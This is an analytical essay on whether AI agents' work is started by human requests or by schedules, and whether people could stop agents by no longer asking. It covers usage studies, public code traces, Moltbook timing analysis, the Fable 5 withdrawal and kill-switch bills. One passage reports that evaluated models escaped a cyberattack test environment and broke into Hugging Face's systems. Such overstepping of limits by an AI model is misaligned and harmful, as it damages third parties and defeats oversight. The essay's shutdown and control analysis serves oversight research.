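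These patterns are also based on shares of conversations, so they show what Claude was working on at different times but not how much work it did. A count of all runs in each hour would be more useful. An agent on an hourly schedule runs as often on Sunday night as on Tuesday afternoon, so a large number of such agents would keep usage from falling very far while people slept.

Cowork's published figures can't supply that count because Anthropic capped the number of sessions it collected each hour, which over-represents quiet periods. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) is based on 1.2 million sessions over three weeks in May 2026, an average of about 2,400 an hour. If there were 10,000 sessions at noon and 3,000 at three in the morning, and the sample took 2,400 from each, it would contain 24% of the midday sessions and 80% of the night ones, and the two hours would look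 equally busy.

Anthropic then sorted the Cowork sessions into 20 kinds of work. The largest, at 33.4%, was business processes and operations, which includes combining scattered updates into one report. A weekly status report would get that label whether a manager asked for it or it ran on a schedule.

### The runs missing from the figures

The most detailed studies of Claude Code cover only interactive use, in which a person and the agent take turns. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions covered use through the command line, the Claude website and the desktop app. It excluded sessions run through other companies' code editors or Anthropic's developer kits, as well as those in "headless" mode, in which a single command starts Claude Code with a prompt and no conversation follows.

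Anthropic has sensible reasons for excluding non-interactive use. Much of it comes from automated tools with Claude Code built into them, and even when there is a user, the company can't follow the session from beginning to end. But scripts usually start agents non-interactively, so the study would probably not include runs like the five a day on Dan Holloran's home computer. Anthropic acknowledges that non-interactive use is "a substantial share of activity" and says finding a way to measure it is a priority for future work.

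It would be a mistake to count everything the study excluded as work that nobody requested. A developer who types a headless command has made a request, and so has one who asks for a repair inside another company's code editor. Let *I* be the number of tool calls in interactive sessions and *E* the number in excluded ones. If a person started every interactive session, the human-started share under the request rule must lie in this range:

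*I*/(*I* + *E*) ≤ human-started share ≤ 1

If the excluded sessions made 30% of all calls, the share could be anywhere from 70% to 100%. If they made 60%, it could be as low as 40%. Anthropic's "substantial" has no number attached, so the lower limit for Claude Code is unknown. The studies also differ in what they leave out:

| Records | What they cover | Runs that no person requested |
|---|---|---|
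| Claude Code turns, to early 2026 | Interactive use | Few or none |
| Claude Code expertise study | About 400,000 interactive sessions | Few or none |
| Codex running times | Turns that users initiated | No batch scripts, and no stated rule for schedules |
| Anthropic API | 998,481 tool calls | Some, without a separate count |
| Claude Cowork | 1.2 million sessions | No stated rule |

All of these records end by June 2026, and Anthropic's February study ends before most of the products with standing triggers came out. As of mid-November, Anthropic had not updated the Economic Index since 26 June. The shares of human-started work may have changed a good deal since then, especially because OpenAI began offering Dots in September.

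The October study of employment at Anthropic comes closest to counting agents' work by what started it, because it separates interactive agents from fully autonomous ones. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the study, the combined hours of both kinds first exceeded employees' hours in March 2026. The ratio of six to one in August excludes fully autonomous agents, so the ratio for all agents must have been higher. Even this distinction doesn't fully show who started the work, because an engineer might have typed the request that started an autonomous agent.

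The companies could probably publish such a count easily for their own products. If a company's service starts an agent at seven in the morning, the company can tell that a schedule started it, and GitHub already records the trigger for nearly every run of its coding agent. Counting API runs is harder because a customer's scheduling program can send a request that looks just like one an employee typed. Anthropic would need its customers to label each run with what started it.

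## What outside records show

Outsiders can't read AI companies' logs, but they can see a good deal of what agents leave behind, such as published websites, changes to public code, forum posts and downloads. These traces are good evidence that agents are doing more, but much weaker evidence of who started the work, because most of them show only who took the last step.

### What each kind of trace is worth

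Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a broken link on a shop's website. The agent saves its repair as a commit, a recorded change to a program's code, and opens a pull request. An outsider may find a line in the commit that names the agent as co-author. The developer's request appears nowhere in the public record, and the commit could look identical if a nightly schedule had started the repair.

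*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, points out that AI code completion inside an editor leaves no explicit traces, while agents leave many. Some of the recorded growth in AI activity therefore probably comes from developers switching from completion to agents, which makes their use of AI countable.

| Trace | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author line naming an agent | An agent worked on the change | Who asked, and how much the agent wrote |
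| Pull request from an agent's own account | The agent submitted the work | Whether a person, a schedule or another agent started it |
| Configuration file for an agent | Somebody prepared the project for an agent | Whether the agent has run recently |
| Posts at nearly equal intervals, day and night | A timer started them | Who set the timer, and when |
| Long posts less than a second apart | Software sent them | Whether a person had just started the software |
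| Download of an agent tool | A person or program installed it | Whether any agent used it |

Only the evenly spaced posts give much evidence about what triggered the agent, and only when the agent acts often enough to show a pattern.

### Websites that agents publish

Vercel hosts websites and apps, and a deployment publishes a new version of one, which may be a test version that only the developers see. In a June 2026 press release, Vercel said that coding agents triggered more than half of deployments, up from fewer than 3% six months earlier. An earlier version of Vercel's *Agentic Infrastructure*, which Digital Applied (2026) dates to about April, put the share at over 30%. Vercel has since updated that post to say more than 50% as of September.

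Two other reported figures, 5% for June 2025 and 21% for February 2026, appear to come from QOSHE's March profile of the company, *This Argentine Billionaire’s Startup Vercel* (2026).

| Date | Share of deployments by coding agents | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 5% | Reported separately |
| About December 2025 | Under 3% | Press release |
| February 2026 | 21% | Reported separately |
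| About April 2026 | Over 30% | Blog post |
| June 2026 | More than half | Press release |
| September 2026 | More than 50% | Updated blog post |

The February figure fits between those before and after it, but the June 2025 figure does not. If Vercel had counted the same way throughout, the agents' share would have fallen by at least 40% in the second half of 2025. That is hard to believe, because pull requests marked as Claude Code's on public GitHub more than doubled between September and December.

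More likely, Vercel changed its counting rule. The April version of the blog post attributed 75% of agent deployments to Claude Code, 6% to the app builders Lovable and v0, and 1.5% to Cursor. An app builder makes a whole website from a typed description, so Vercel might have counted it as a coding agent in one figure but not in another. Vercel may also have become better at recognising agents, or the 5% may have measured something slightly different, such as a share of projects. Vercel has not published its rule, so this is a guess. The September figure also doesn't show growth since June, because both figures are given only as "more than half".

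An agent may deploy a website because a person has just asked it to. Suppose one developer publishes four versions of a site by hand. Another types a single request, and her agent saves six commits, each of which Vercel automatically publishes as a test version. Agents then account for six of the ten deployments, or 60%, although people started all of the work. If the first developer also has an agent do the publishing, the figure rises to 100%, even though people still start all of the work.

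People did not necessarily deploy less as agents deployed more. Vercel said in the same blog post that weekly deployments had doubled in three months. If they went from 100 to 200 and agents made 30% of the new total, agents made 60 and everyone else made 140. So the deployments Vercel did not attribute to agents must have grown by at least 40%, unless the agents' share was well above 30%.

Some work on Vercel begins without a human request. The company's own agent, in public testing since June, can investigate a fault after an alert and propose a repair for a person to approve. Vercel hasn't said how many deployments start this way. It also sells services for running agents, so it has a reason to emphasise the most impressive total.

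### Agent signals in public code

The Coding Agents Index, from the research group Amplifying, looks for signs of agents in public code on GitHub. The August edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found such signs in 21% of 600 recent pull requests. The December edition, with data to 1 December, found them in 17.8% of 1,990.

The apparent decline is probably not real. The latest sample behind the August figure dates from 10 June, so the comparison covers nearly six months. If the samples were random, their margins of error would be about 3.3 and 1.7 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap. They aren't random, because Amplifying takes the most recent pull requests at particular moments. Dependency bots, older programs that propose updates to the components a project uses, made up another 19% of the first sample but 7.4% of the second. That large a change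 suggests that the results depend heavily on when the samples are taken.

Amplifying's other counts rose. Across 32 programming languages, the share of pull requests with an agent signal went from 22% in July to 30.1% in October. Claude Code's marked pull requests increased from about 514,000 a week in August to 1.9 million in late November. Its share could have stayed at 17% or 18% over those three months only if the total number of public pull requests had nearly quadrupled. Some of these figures must be wrong or cover different things, so it would be unwise to base an argument on the difference between 17.8% and 30.1%.

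According to Amplifying's *Methodology*, every count is a minimum, for several reasons:

- Private code is invisible, and that includes most of what companies write.
- A "squash merge", which combines several commits into one, removes the agent's signature.
- Teams can switch signatures off.
- Twelve of the 34 agents that Amplifying tracks work under the developer's own name and leave no signal it can detect.

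The signals that identify an agent's work can also break. Weekly pull requests from Jules, Google's coding agent, fell from 22,843 in August to 9 in November, and those from GitHub's Copilot agent fell from 13,954 to 170. Near-total drops for two products in three months look more like a change in how the agents identify their work than a real decline, though Amplifying treats the Copilot decline as real because it counts that agent's account directly. OpenAI's Codex also briefly seemed to vanish from the index in November 2025, after an old signal stopped working.

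These gaps may distort the human-started share because they affect some kinds of agents more than others. Agents inside a code editor, where a developer is usually present, often leave no mark. Agents that run from the command line tend to sign their work, and they are also the easiest to start from a script. The visible sample may therefore overrepresent runs that nobody requested, though Amplifying doesn't record what started each run.

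Amplifying reports that 44% of 268 merged pull requests in larger or company-owned projects had a human reviewer. It counts a reviewer only if that person is not the author, so the other 56% may include changes that a developer requested from Claude Code, read carefully and merged under her own name.

Usage records that companies share with an outside firm have a similar gap. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, Jellyfish Research analysed Claude Code records from Jellyfish's business customers. The records have no field for how a session started, and the researchers did not try to infer it from other fields. The median session lasted one minute, and one in a thousand lasted more than 94 minutes. In 83% of the longest turns, a person was active for no more than 30% of the time. But a long run can involve very little work. The researchers examined a few of the longest runs and found that one was a scheduled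 job that checked something every ten minutes and produced nothing, and another had spent over three hours waiting for automated tests.

### Timing as evidence on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Posts in which agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness or start a religion made headlines, and readers wondered whether people were behind them. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. The news site 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent, so the account name on a post didn't prove that an agent had written it.

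Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the two by timing. Ning Li, of Tsinghua University, reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat posts at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever it suits them. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of gaps ÷ mean gap

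Take two accounts with five posts each, and so four gaps:

| Gaps in minutes | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 31, 29, 30 | 30 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 2, 3, 200, 5 | 52.5 | 85.2 | 1.6 |

The second account's gaps differ from their mean by −50.5, −49.5, 147.5 and −47.5 minutes. The squares of these differences average about 7,253, and the square root is 85.2. Dividing this square root by the mean lets Li compare an agent that posts every half hour with one that posts every six hours.

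Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Only accounts with at least five posts received a score:

| Coefficient | Li's classification | Accounts | Share of scored accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
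| No score | Fewer than five posts | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

The often-quoted 15.3% and 54.8% are thus shares of fewer than a fifth of the accounts. They are also shares of accounts, not posts, and the median autonomous account posted 11.3 times a day, compared with 5.0 for the median human-influenced one. If every account had posted at its group's median rate, the autonomous accounts, which make up 22% of these two groups, would have written 39% of the groups' posts.

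Irregular timing is weak evidence of human involvement. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), a later study of Moltbook, posting on the hour or half-hour around the clock for a week is strong evidence of automation. But an agent can post off schedule because another user mentions it, the site makes it wait and retry, or somebody closes the laptop it runs on. It can also wake on time and decide not to post.

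That last possibility alone can make the test fail. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts at a random fraction *p* of its heartbeats. Over many posts, its coefficient approaches √(1 − *p*). If it posts at half its heartbeats, it scores about 0.71, which Li would classify as mixed, although no person was involved after setup. It would have to post at more than three quarters of its heartbeats to count as autonomous.

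Errors also occur in the other direction. The four gaps between five randomly timed posts would still give a coefficient below 0.5 about 20% of the time, though this chance falls quickly with more posts. So some of the 1,510 "autonomous" accounts may have had no schedule.

### The shutdown as a check

Li could not directly measure how often the method was right, because Li had no set of accounts whose operators had confirmed who started each post. The content of posts didn't help, since promotional or theatrical language was no more common at one end of the scale than at the other. Li instead used the aftermath of a security breach that had forced Moltbook offline. When the site came back on 3 February, every agent needed new login credentials, and Li expected accounts that people were actively running to return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular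 timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

The shutdown could have produced this result by itself, which weakens the check. An account that posted both before and after the shutdown has one very long gap in its record. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but doesn't mention removing this one. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for the whole fortnight, except during a 44-hour shutdown, would have a coefficient of about 1.1, so Li's rule would classify it as human-influenced. Accounts that came back within hours were especially likely to have been active before the shutdown, and so to have this gap.

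Li also gives two incompatible explanations for the return. In one passage, Li says autonomous agents came back late because their operators first had to notice the problem and log them in again. In another, Li says 47.9% of accounts active from 3 to 6 February were autonomous because such agents needed no reconfiguration and returned before people did. Both percentages could still be right, since they cover different periods. But the check would count as a success whichever group came back first, so it does little to validate the method.

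The length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li puts it at about 44 hours, but the start and end times in Li's paper are almost 68 hours apart. Li's data also include 101 comments from four heavily automated accounts on 2 February, when the site was supposedly offline, and *Autoreflection* quotes a post from the same day. Li acknowledges working under extreme time pressure and warns that errors may remain.

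Very fast posting is stronger evidence of automation than uneven posting is of a person. An agent called eudaemon_0 made 6,224 comments in eleven days. *Autoreflection* found two of them, each over 700 characters, posted less than a thousandth of a second apart, which is faster than anyone can type. But fast posting can also be part of a campaign run by a person. Four other accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial sample, nearly all on one day. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person was running all four by script, though that person may have typed only a single command.

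None of the six widely shared themes that Li traced, including the claims of consciousness and the new religion, began with an account that posted at clearly regular intervals. Those posts therefore don't prove that agents developed such ideas spontaneously, because people could easily have been prompting the accounts. The number of Moltbook's agents that ran without requests remains unknown.

### Watching agents directly

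*Agents of Chaos* relies less on guesswork because its researchers ran the agents themselves. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 testing a handful of OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, a chat server and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual computers. People were involved in most of what the agents did.

The agents could have continued tasks on their own. For example, an agent setting up an email account could have written the remaining steps into its heartbeat checklist, or scheduled a job, and made progress each time it ran. The researchers very rarely saw this. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions, even when they had been told to act autonomously, as one called Ash had.

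Faulty software partly explains this, since scheduled jobs often failed to start. An update on 10 February fixed some of the faults, but the researchers still did not see agents use heartbeats or schedules in this way without explicit instructions. This is some evidence against the idea that an agent with a timer will naturally find more to do.

However, this evidence is limited in size and fairly old. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and companies have since released several generations of stronger models. The researchers also constantly sent messages to test the agents' weaknesses, which would raise the share of activity that humans started.

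### Tools that let agents act

Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied 177,436 publicly available agent tools in *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Stein used a model to sort them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it, and "action tools" that change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, also titled *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting figure as 24%.

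Stein describes this as a change in usage, but downloads are a poor measure of use, as with MCP's developer kits. Tools come in packages called servers, and Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool in it. If a developer installs a server with eight action tools and two reading tools, the count includes eight uses of action tools even if her agent only ever reads. The count also leaves out agents' use of servers hosted elsewhere, which need no download. Stein found download data for only 3,854 of 19,388 servers and cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers were trying out.

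The trend is still informative because an agent's tools determine what it could do unattended. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. An unattended agent that can only read a bank balance is much less worrying than one that can also transfer money. But as Stein notes, an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on its tools.

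### What bears on the human-started share

Of these records, only Li's timing data and the observations in *Agents of Chaos* bear directly on who started the work. The timing data covers thousands of accounts, but it often isn't enough to distinguish a person from an agent that acts at irregular times. Direct observation is much more reliable for each action but covers very few agents. Neither supports an estimate of how often agents in general start work without a request.

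The figures from Vercel, Amplifying and Stein show that agents do more, or could do more, but all of them would rise in the same way whether people typed more requests or typed none and set more schedules. At most, they set loose limits on the human-started share. If agents made 55% of Vercel's deployments and people made the rest by hand, that share could be anywhere from 45% to 100% under the request rule.

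The GitHub session records that Richards and colleagues collected are more useful for this purpose than any count of finished work, because they list what triggered each session. Vercel could narrow its own range with similar records, but only if the agents' makers told it what started each run, since the deployment doesn't show this.

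## Whether stopping requests would stop the AI

The claim that people can just stop asking is an argument with four premises:

1. The AI acts only when somebody asks it to.
2. Work already under way ends when people stop asking.
3. The people who would want the AI stopped are the people who ask it to act.
4. Those people can afford to stop.

If all four are true, an AI that goes wrong will soon stop because its users will stop making requests, but it may carry on if any of them is false. To keep the test simple, we assume that the agent never resists by hiding, copying itself or interfering with anyone who tries to switch it off.

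The premises can fail separately, and different deployments fail on different ones:

| Deployment | Acts only when asked | Work soon ends | The askers would object | They can afford to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Coding agent that waits for requests | Yes | When the run ends | Usually | Usually |
| Inbox agent on a schedule | No | No | Usually | Usually |
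| Another company's agent that affects you | Perhaps | Perhaps | Often not | Perhaps |
| Agents that have replaced a firm's staff | Often not | Often not | Partly | Often not |

Even when a chatbot responds only to requests, the people it harms can't always stop it, because someone else may be making the requests. If a user is happy with the fake restaurant reviews a chatbot writes for her, the restaurant can't make her stop.

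### Schedules run until somebody stops them

The first premise holds for a chat window but not for any agent with a standing trigger. The team in the earlier example would still have had 44 runs and 560 tool calls that day even if nobody had typed anything.

Defenders of the argument reply that a person set each of those triggers and can delete it. That is correct, whether or not we say that the person also started each run. But someone then has to act to stop the agent. An agent that depends on requests stops when its user falls ill, loses interest or leaves the company, much as a train with a dead man's handle brakes if the driver lets go. A scheduled agent keeps running in all three cases, and to stop it somebody has to remember the schedule, find it and have permission to delete it.

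A company could restore some of the original protection by making schedules expire. If each schedule lapsed unless its owner renewed it every 30 days, a forgotten agent would run for a month at most. But owners would have to keep renewing the schedules they wanted, which would bring back a little of the repeated work they had set up the schedules to avoid.

Another reply is that runs cost money, so somebody will eventually question the bill. This check works well for expensive agents but badly for cheap ones. If a heartbeat costs two cents and wakes an agent every half hour, the heartbeats cost 96 cents a day, or about $350 a year, which a company with hundreds of software subscriptions could easily overlook. Prepaid credit is a better safeguard than a monthly bill because the agent stops when the credit runs out, even if nobody reads the statement.

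### How much work is already under way

When people stop asking, the runs they have already started continue. A standard result from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the average number in progress:

runs in progress = requests per hour × average length of a run in hours

Suppose a company's staff make 10,000 requests an hour. If the average run lasts 45 seconds, about 125 runs are in progress at any moment, and nearly all of them will finish within a few minutes. If the average run lasts 45 minutes, 7,500 are in progress, and some may go on for hours. The second premise therefore becomes less reliable as people give agents longer tasks, even if the number of requests doesn't rise.

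Stopping requests has no effect when a requested run sets a trigger for later runs. Cloudflare's project-managing agent, for instance, schedules each step of its plan after finishing the last. Its user may have made a single request weeks ago, and the agent needs no more requests to continue.

Defenders of the view that people could just stop using an agent can point to limits on time, rounds or spending, which end a run without anyone interrupting it. With such limits, the agent does stop once people stop making requests, provided somebody set the limits beforehand and they also cover anything the run schedules for later. A limit of one hour per run does little if the agent can start a new run every hour.

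Some effects remain after an agent stops. If an agent has ordered 10,000 paper bags, switching it off will not cancel the order. An abrupt stop can also make things worse, for example if the agent has deleted the old copy of a customer list but has not yet saved the new one.

### People who never asked for anything

The third premise is the easiest to miss, because people tend to picture themselves as the user when they imagine an AI going wrong. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent was running on OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out complex cyberattacks, and the models broke out of the test environment.

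The first premise arguably held here, because OpenAI had prompted the models to look for ways to attack as part of an evaluation. But Hugging Face had made no request that it could withdraw. It could defend its computers and find out whose agent this was, but only OpenAI could stop the evaluation.

Less dramatic cases are probably far more common. A job applicant can't switch off the agent that sorts an employer's applications. If a shop owner's agent archives a customer's complaint, the customer may not know that the agent exists. The owner could stop it, but she sees only a tidy inbox. People need to notice a problem before they can want to stop it, and the person best able to stop an agent is often badly placed to notice the harm.

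People affected by an agent can still complain, take their business elsewhere, sue, or ask a regulator to step in. These remedies are familiar from other products and often work, but they are slower than closing an app. They also require somebody to identify the agent's owner, which can be difficult when several companies' agents have handled the same task.

### Who can stop what

Most agents have several people or organisations above them who could stop them:

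| Who | What they can stop | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected by someone else's agent | Nothing directly, though they may be able to block its messages | The agent |
| User | Their own requests, and often the run they are watching | Schedules and other people's runs |
| Person who set the trigger | All future runs from that trigger | A run in progress, and triggers that others set |
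| Employer | Its own agents, by closing their accounts and cancelling their access keys | The agents of its suppliers and customers |
| Platform that hosts the agents | Any agent on its service, or all of them | Agents that the same customers run elsewhere |
| Model provider | Use of its models through servers it controls | Agents that switch to another model, and copies of models that people have downloaded |
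| Government | Whatever it can order companies in its jurisdiction to stop | Agents abroad, and those on models that the order omits |

The user and the person who set the trigger usually know best what a particular agent is for, but they can stop little beyond that agent. A model provider can stop far more by cutting access, but it usually knows little about any one run, may have to cut off harmless users along with harmful ones, and earns money from the runs. Relying on providers to cut access therefore replaces the user's decision with one by a company or government that may not know anything is wrong with the agent.

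### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States government intervened at the upper end of this chain in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable widely available model, built for long agent tasks. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company an export control order covering Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented.

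The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after hearing of a way to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the finding too minor to justify a recall, but it complied. Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it disabled Fable 5 and a second model for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

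Other companies then had to act as well. Late that evening, Amazon's cloud service said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot on the same day. This was an impressive demonstration that somebody can switch off a leading AI model within hours and without users' agreement.

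Many of the agents that had been using Fable 5 kept running. The order named two models, so Anthropic's others stayed available, and platforms moved their customers' agents to those. Notion, which makes software for notes and office work, told customers in a status notice that custom agents set to Fable 5 would use an older model, Opus 4.8, instead (copied in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596*, 2026). The substitution lasted almost 19 days.

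Cosmic, a company that hosts website content and agents that work on it, did the same. In *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, Spiro (2026) says that Cosmic rerouted every agent and workflow that had used Fable 5, and that customers' agents "kept running with zero downtime". Customers didn't have to do anything. Spiro was advertising Cosmic's reliability, so "zero downtime" may be an exaggeration, but the rerouting is consistent with what Notion did.

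The change was less smooth for people who had built their own systems. Programs that called Fable 5 by name received errors until somebody edited them. A writer at ServeTheHome, a website about computer hardware, had a programming workflow "stopped in its tracks" because Opus did the work much less accurately. Kondratiuk (2026), a developer who moved an important workflow to a backup model, described the problems in *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*. A reader, Daniel Nwaneri, commented that the worrying failure was a silent one, in which the workflow appeared to run but did nothing, whereas an outage at least makes it clear to the owner that something has stopped.

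Withdrawing a model also leaves the triggers in place. Spiro explains that when a scheduled agent on Cosmic can't complete a run, it logs a failure and skips that cycle. The schedule then starts the agent again at the next scheduled time. If nobody had switched such an agent to another model or deleted it, it would have kept failing until the model returned and then resumed its work without anyone deciding to restart it.

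The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Cosmic's rerouted agents stayed on Opus 4.8 unless their owners switched them back.

The order restricted the two models the government wanted to restrict. But stopping a model doesn't stop the agents that use it if another model can do the job. To stop the agents, a government would have to restrict every adequate substitute or order the platforms to suspend the agents. Anthropic complained that applying the same standard to the whole industry would halt nearly all new releases, but even that would have left agents running on the models already available.

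The episode is a poor test of whether firms can operate without AI. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, hardly long enough for anyone to depend on it, and Opus 4.8 was a cheaper alternative. A better test would be a month without any model good enough to run agents, but nobody has tried that.

### Whether firms can afford to stop

The fourth premise is usually true for one person with a chat window, who loses only some convenience by giving up the chatbot. Stopping becomes harder for a firm as it reorganises around its agents. Suppose a retailer's email agent takes over from five people who each handled 100 messages a day. In the first month, the retailer can switch the agent off and give the work back to them. A year later, those five people have other jobs. If replacing them takes 60 working days, stopping the agent creates a backlog of up to 30,000 messages.

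Competition raises the cost further. Imagine ten firms in one market. Each gains $5 million a year from using agents, and each firm's agents cause $1 million of harm to every firm in the market, including its own, perhaps through fraud or unreliable information. If *n* firms use agents, the yearly results in millions of dollars are:

firm that uses agents: 5 − *n*

firm that does not: −*n*

When all ten firms use agents, each loses $5 million. If one firm stops while the other nine continue, it loses $9 million, or $4 million more. If all ten stopped together, each would be $5 million better off. So every firm could want the agents gone and still have a good reason to keep its own. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the customers a firm might lose to its rivals, which would make stopping alone even more expensive.

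*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to whole societies, arguing that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI system seizing power. Firms and governments that replace people with AI tend to outcompete those that don't, and pressure to do so in one part of society adds to the pressure in others. The change also weakens the usual means of correcting it. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens' work less, so it has less reason to listen to them. If so, the third premise weakens along with the fourth, because those who could stop the AI no longer depend on those who want it stopped. The paper adds that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of control.

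The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less worried in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades because organisations change slowly even when technology advances quickly. That would give people time to develop controls. They also doubt that competition generally rewards recklessness, since a firm that controls its AI badly may lose money. They give the example of self-driving cars, where Waymo's safety record helped it to expand while less careful companies dropped out. They note that where competition does encourage firms to neglect safety, governments have long experience of regulating other industries with the same problem.

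The ten-firm example shows where the two accounts differ. A firm will stop without any law or agreement if the harm it suffers from its own agents exceeds the $5 million it gains. Only $1 million of the $10 million in harm falls on the firm responsible, so it carries on. If $6 million did, it would stop. Self-driving cars are closer to the $6 million case, because a crash is visible, investigators can tell whose car it was, and the company may lose its permit. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about harm that is spread thinly and hard to trace to one firm. The two accounts could both be right about different kinds of harm.

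They disagree more directly about how fast AI spreads. Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025 that AI was already spreading faster than their theory allowed, including in cautious professions. The Codex figures described earlier give each side some support. Users' requests grew much larger within five months, but fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts used Codex.

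*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' gradual scenario, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI continues to progress without interruption while people lose their power. That assumption does need defending, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society whose institutions were failing might struggle to maintain them. If AI stopped for that reason, however, it would be unpleasant for people and not something they had chosen.

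On present evidence, the fourth premise is true for most individuals and for firms that have only recently adopted agents. It becomes less true as firms lose the staff and skills they would need to go back to working without them. The June withdrawal also revealed a commercial incentive that neither side emphasises. Platforms compete to keep customers from ever having to go without agents, so they build automatic substitutes. This is good service, but agents may therefore keep running through events that would otherwise have shown customers how much they depended on agents.

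### Legal powers to stop an AI system

Law can help with the last two premises by giving someone other than the user the power to stop a system, and by making a firm pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. In the ten-firm example, a firm that had to pay for all $10 million of the harm it caused would give up its agents to save money.

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct duty. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The last requirement addresses the half-replaced customer list, since just cutting the power might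 not leave the system in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so an agent that sorts a shop's email would probably fall outside it. It gives the stop button to people chosen by the organisation using the system, not to the job applicants. It also doesn't mention schedules or event rules, so a company might provide a button that stops the current run but doesn't prevent the next one.

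The duty is not yet in force either. It was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed it, as the law firm Cooley explains. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery. Until then, Article 14 does not oblige a European company to provide a stop button, though it may do so because its customers want one.

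The United States has no equivalent federal law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said in a July statement, which Roll Call quotes, that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can actually shut them down. Members of Congress have since put several proposals forward. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three most comprehensive ones as of 4 December, and Roll Call describes a narrower bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July:

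| Proposal | Power to stop a model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran's bill | The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, and companies would need a "kill switch" | A federal agency would still have to decide which companies, models and incidents it covers |
| SAFE AI Act | The commerce secretary could block a release or issue an emergency order to halt a model | Most other measures would take 18 months to start |
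| MONITOR Act | No advanced model could come out without approval | Testing would depend on independent organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | The government could block dangerous models | It sets no binding federal safety standards |

None of the three comprehensive proposals is law. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, a company that ignored a shutdown order could pay up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says its emergency power is meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

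The SAFE AI Act also comes closest to helping people in Hugging Face's position, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Developers would then have a financial reason to prevent such harm, or to stop a system that caused it, even if all their paying customers were satisfied.

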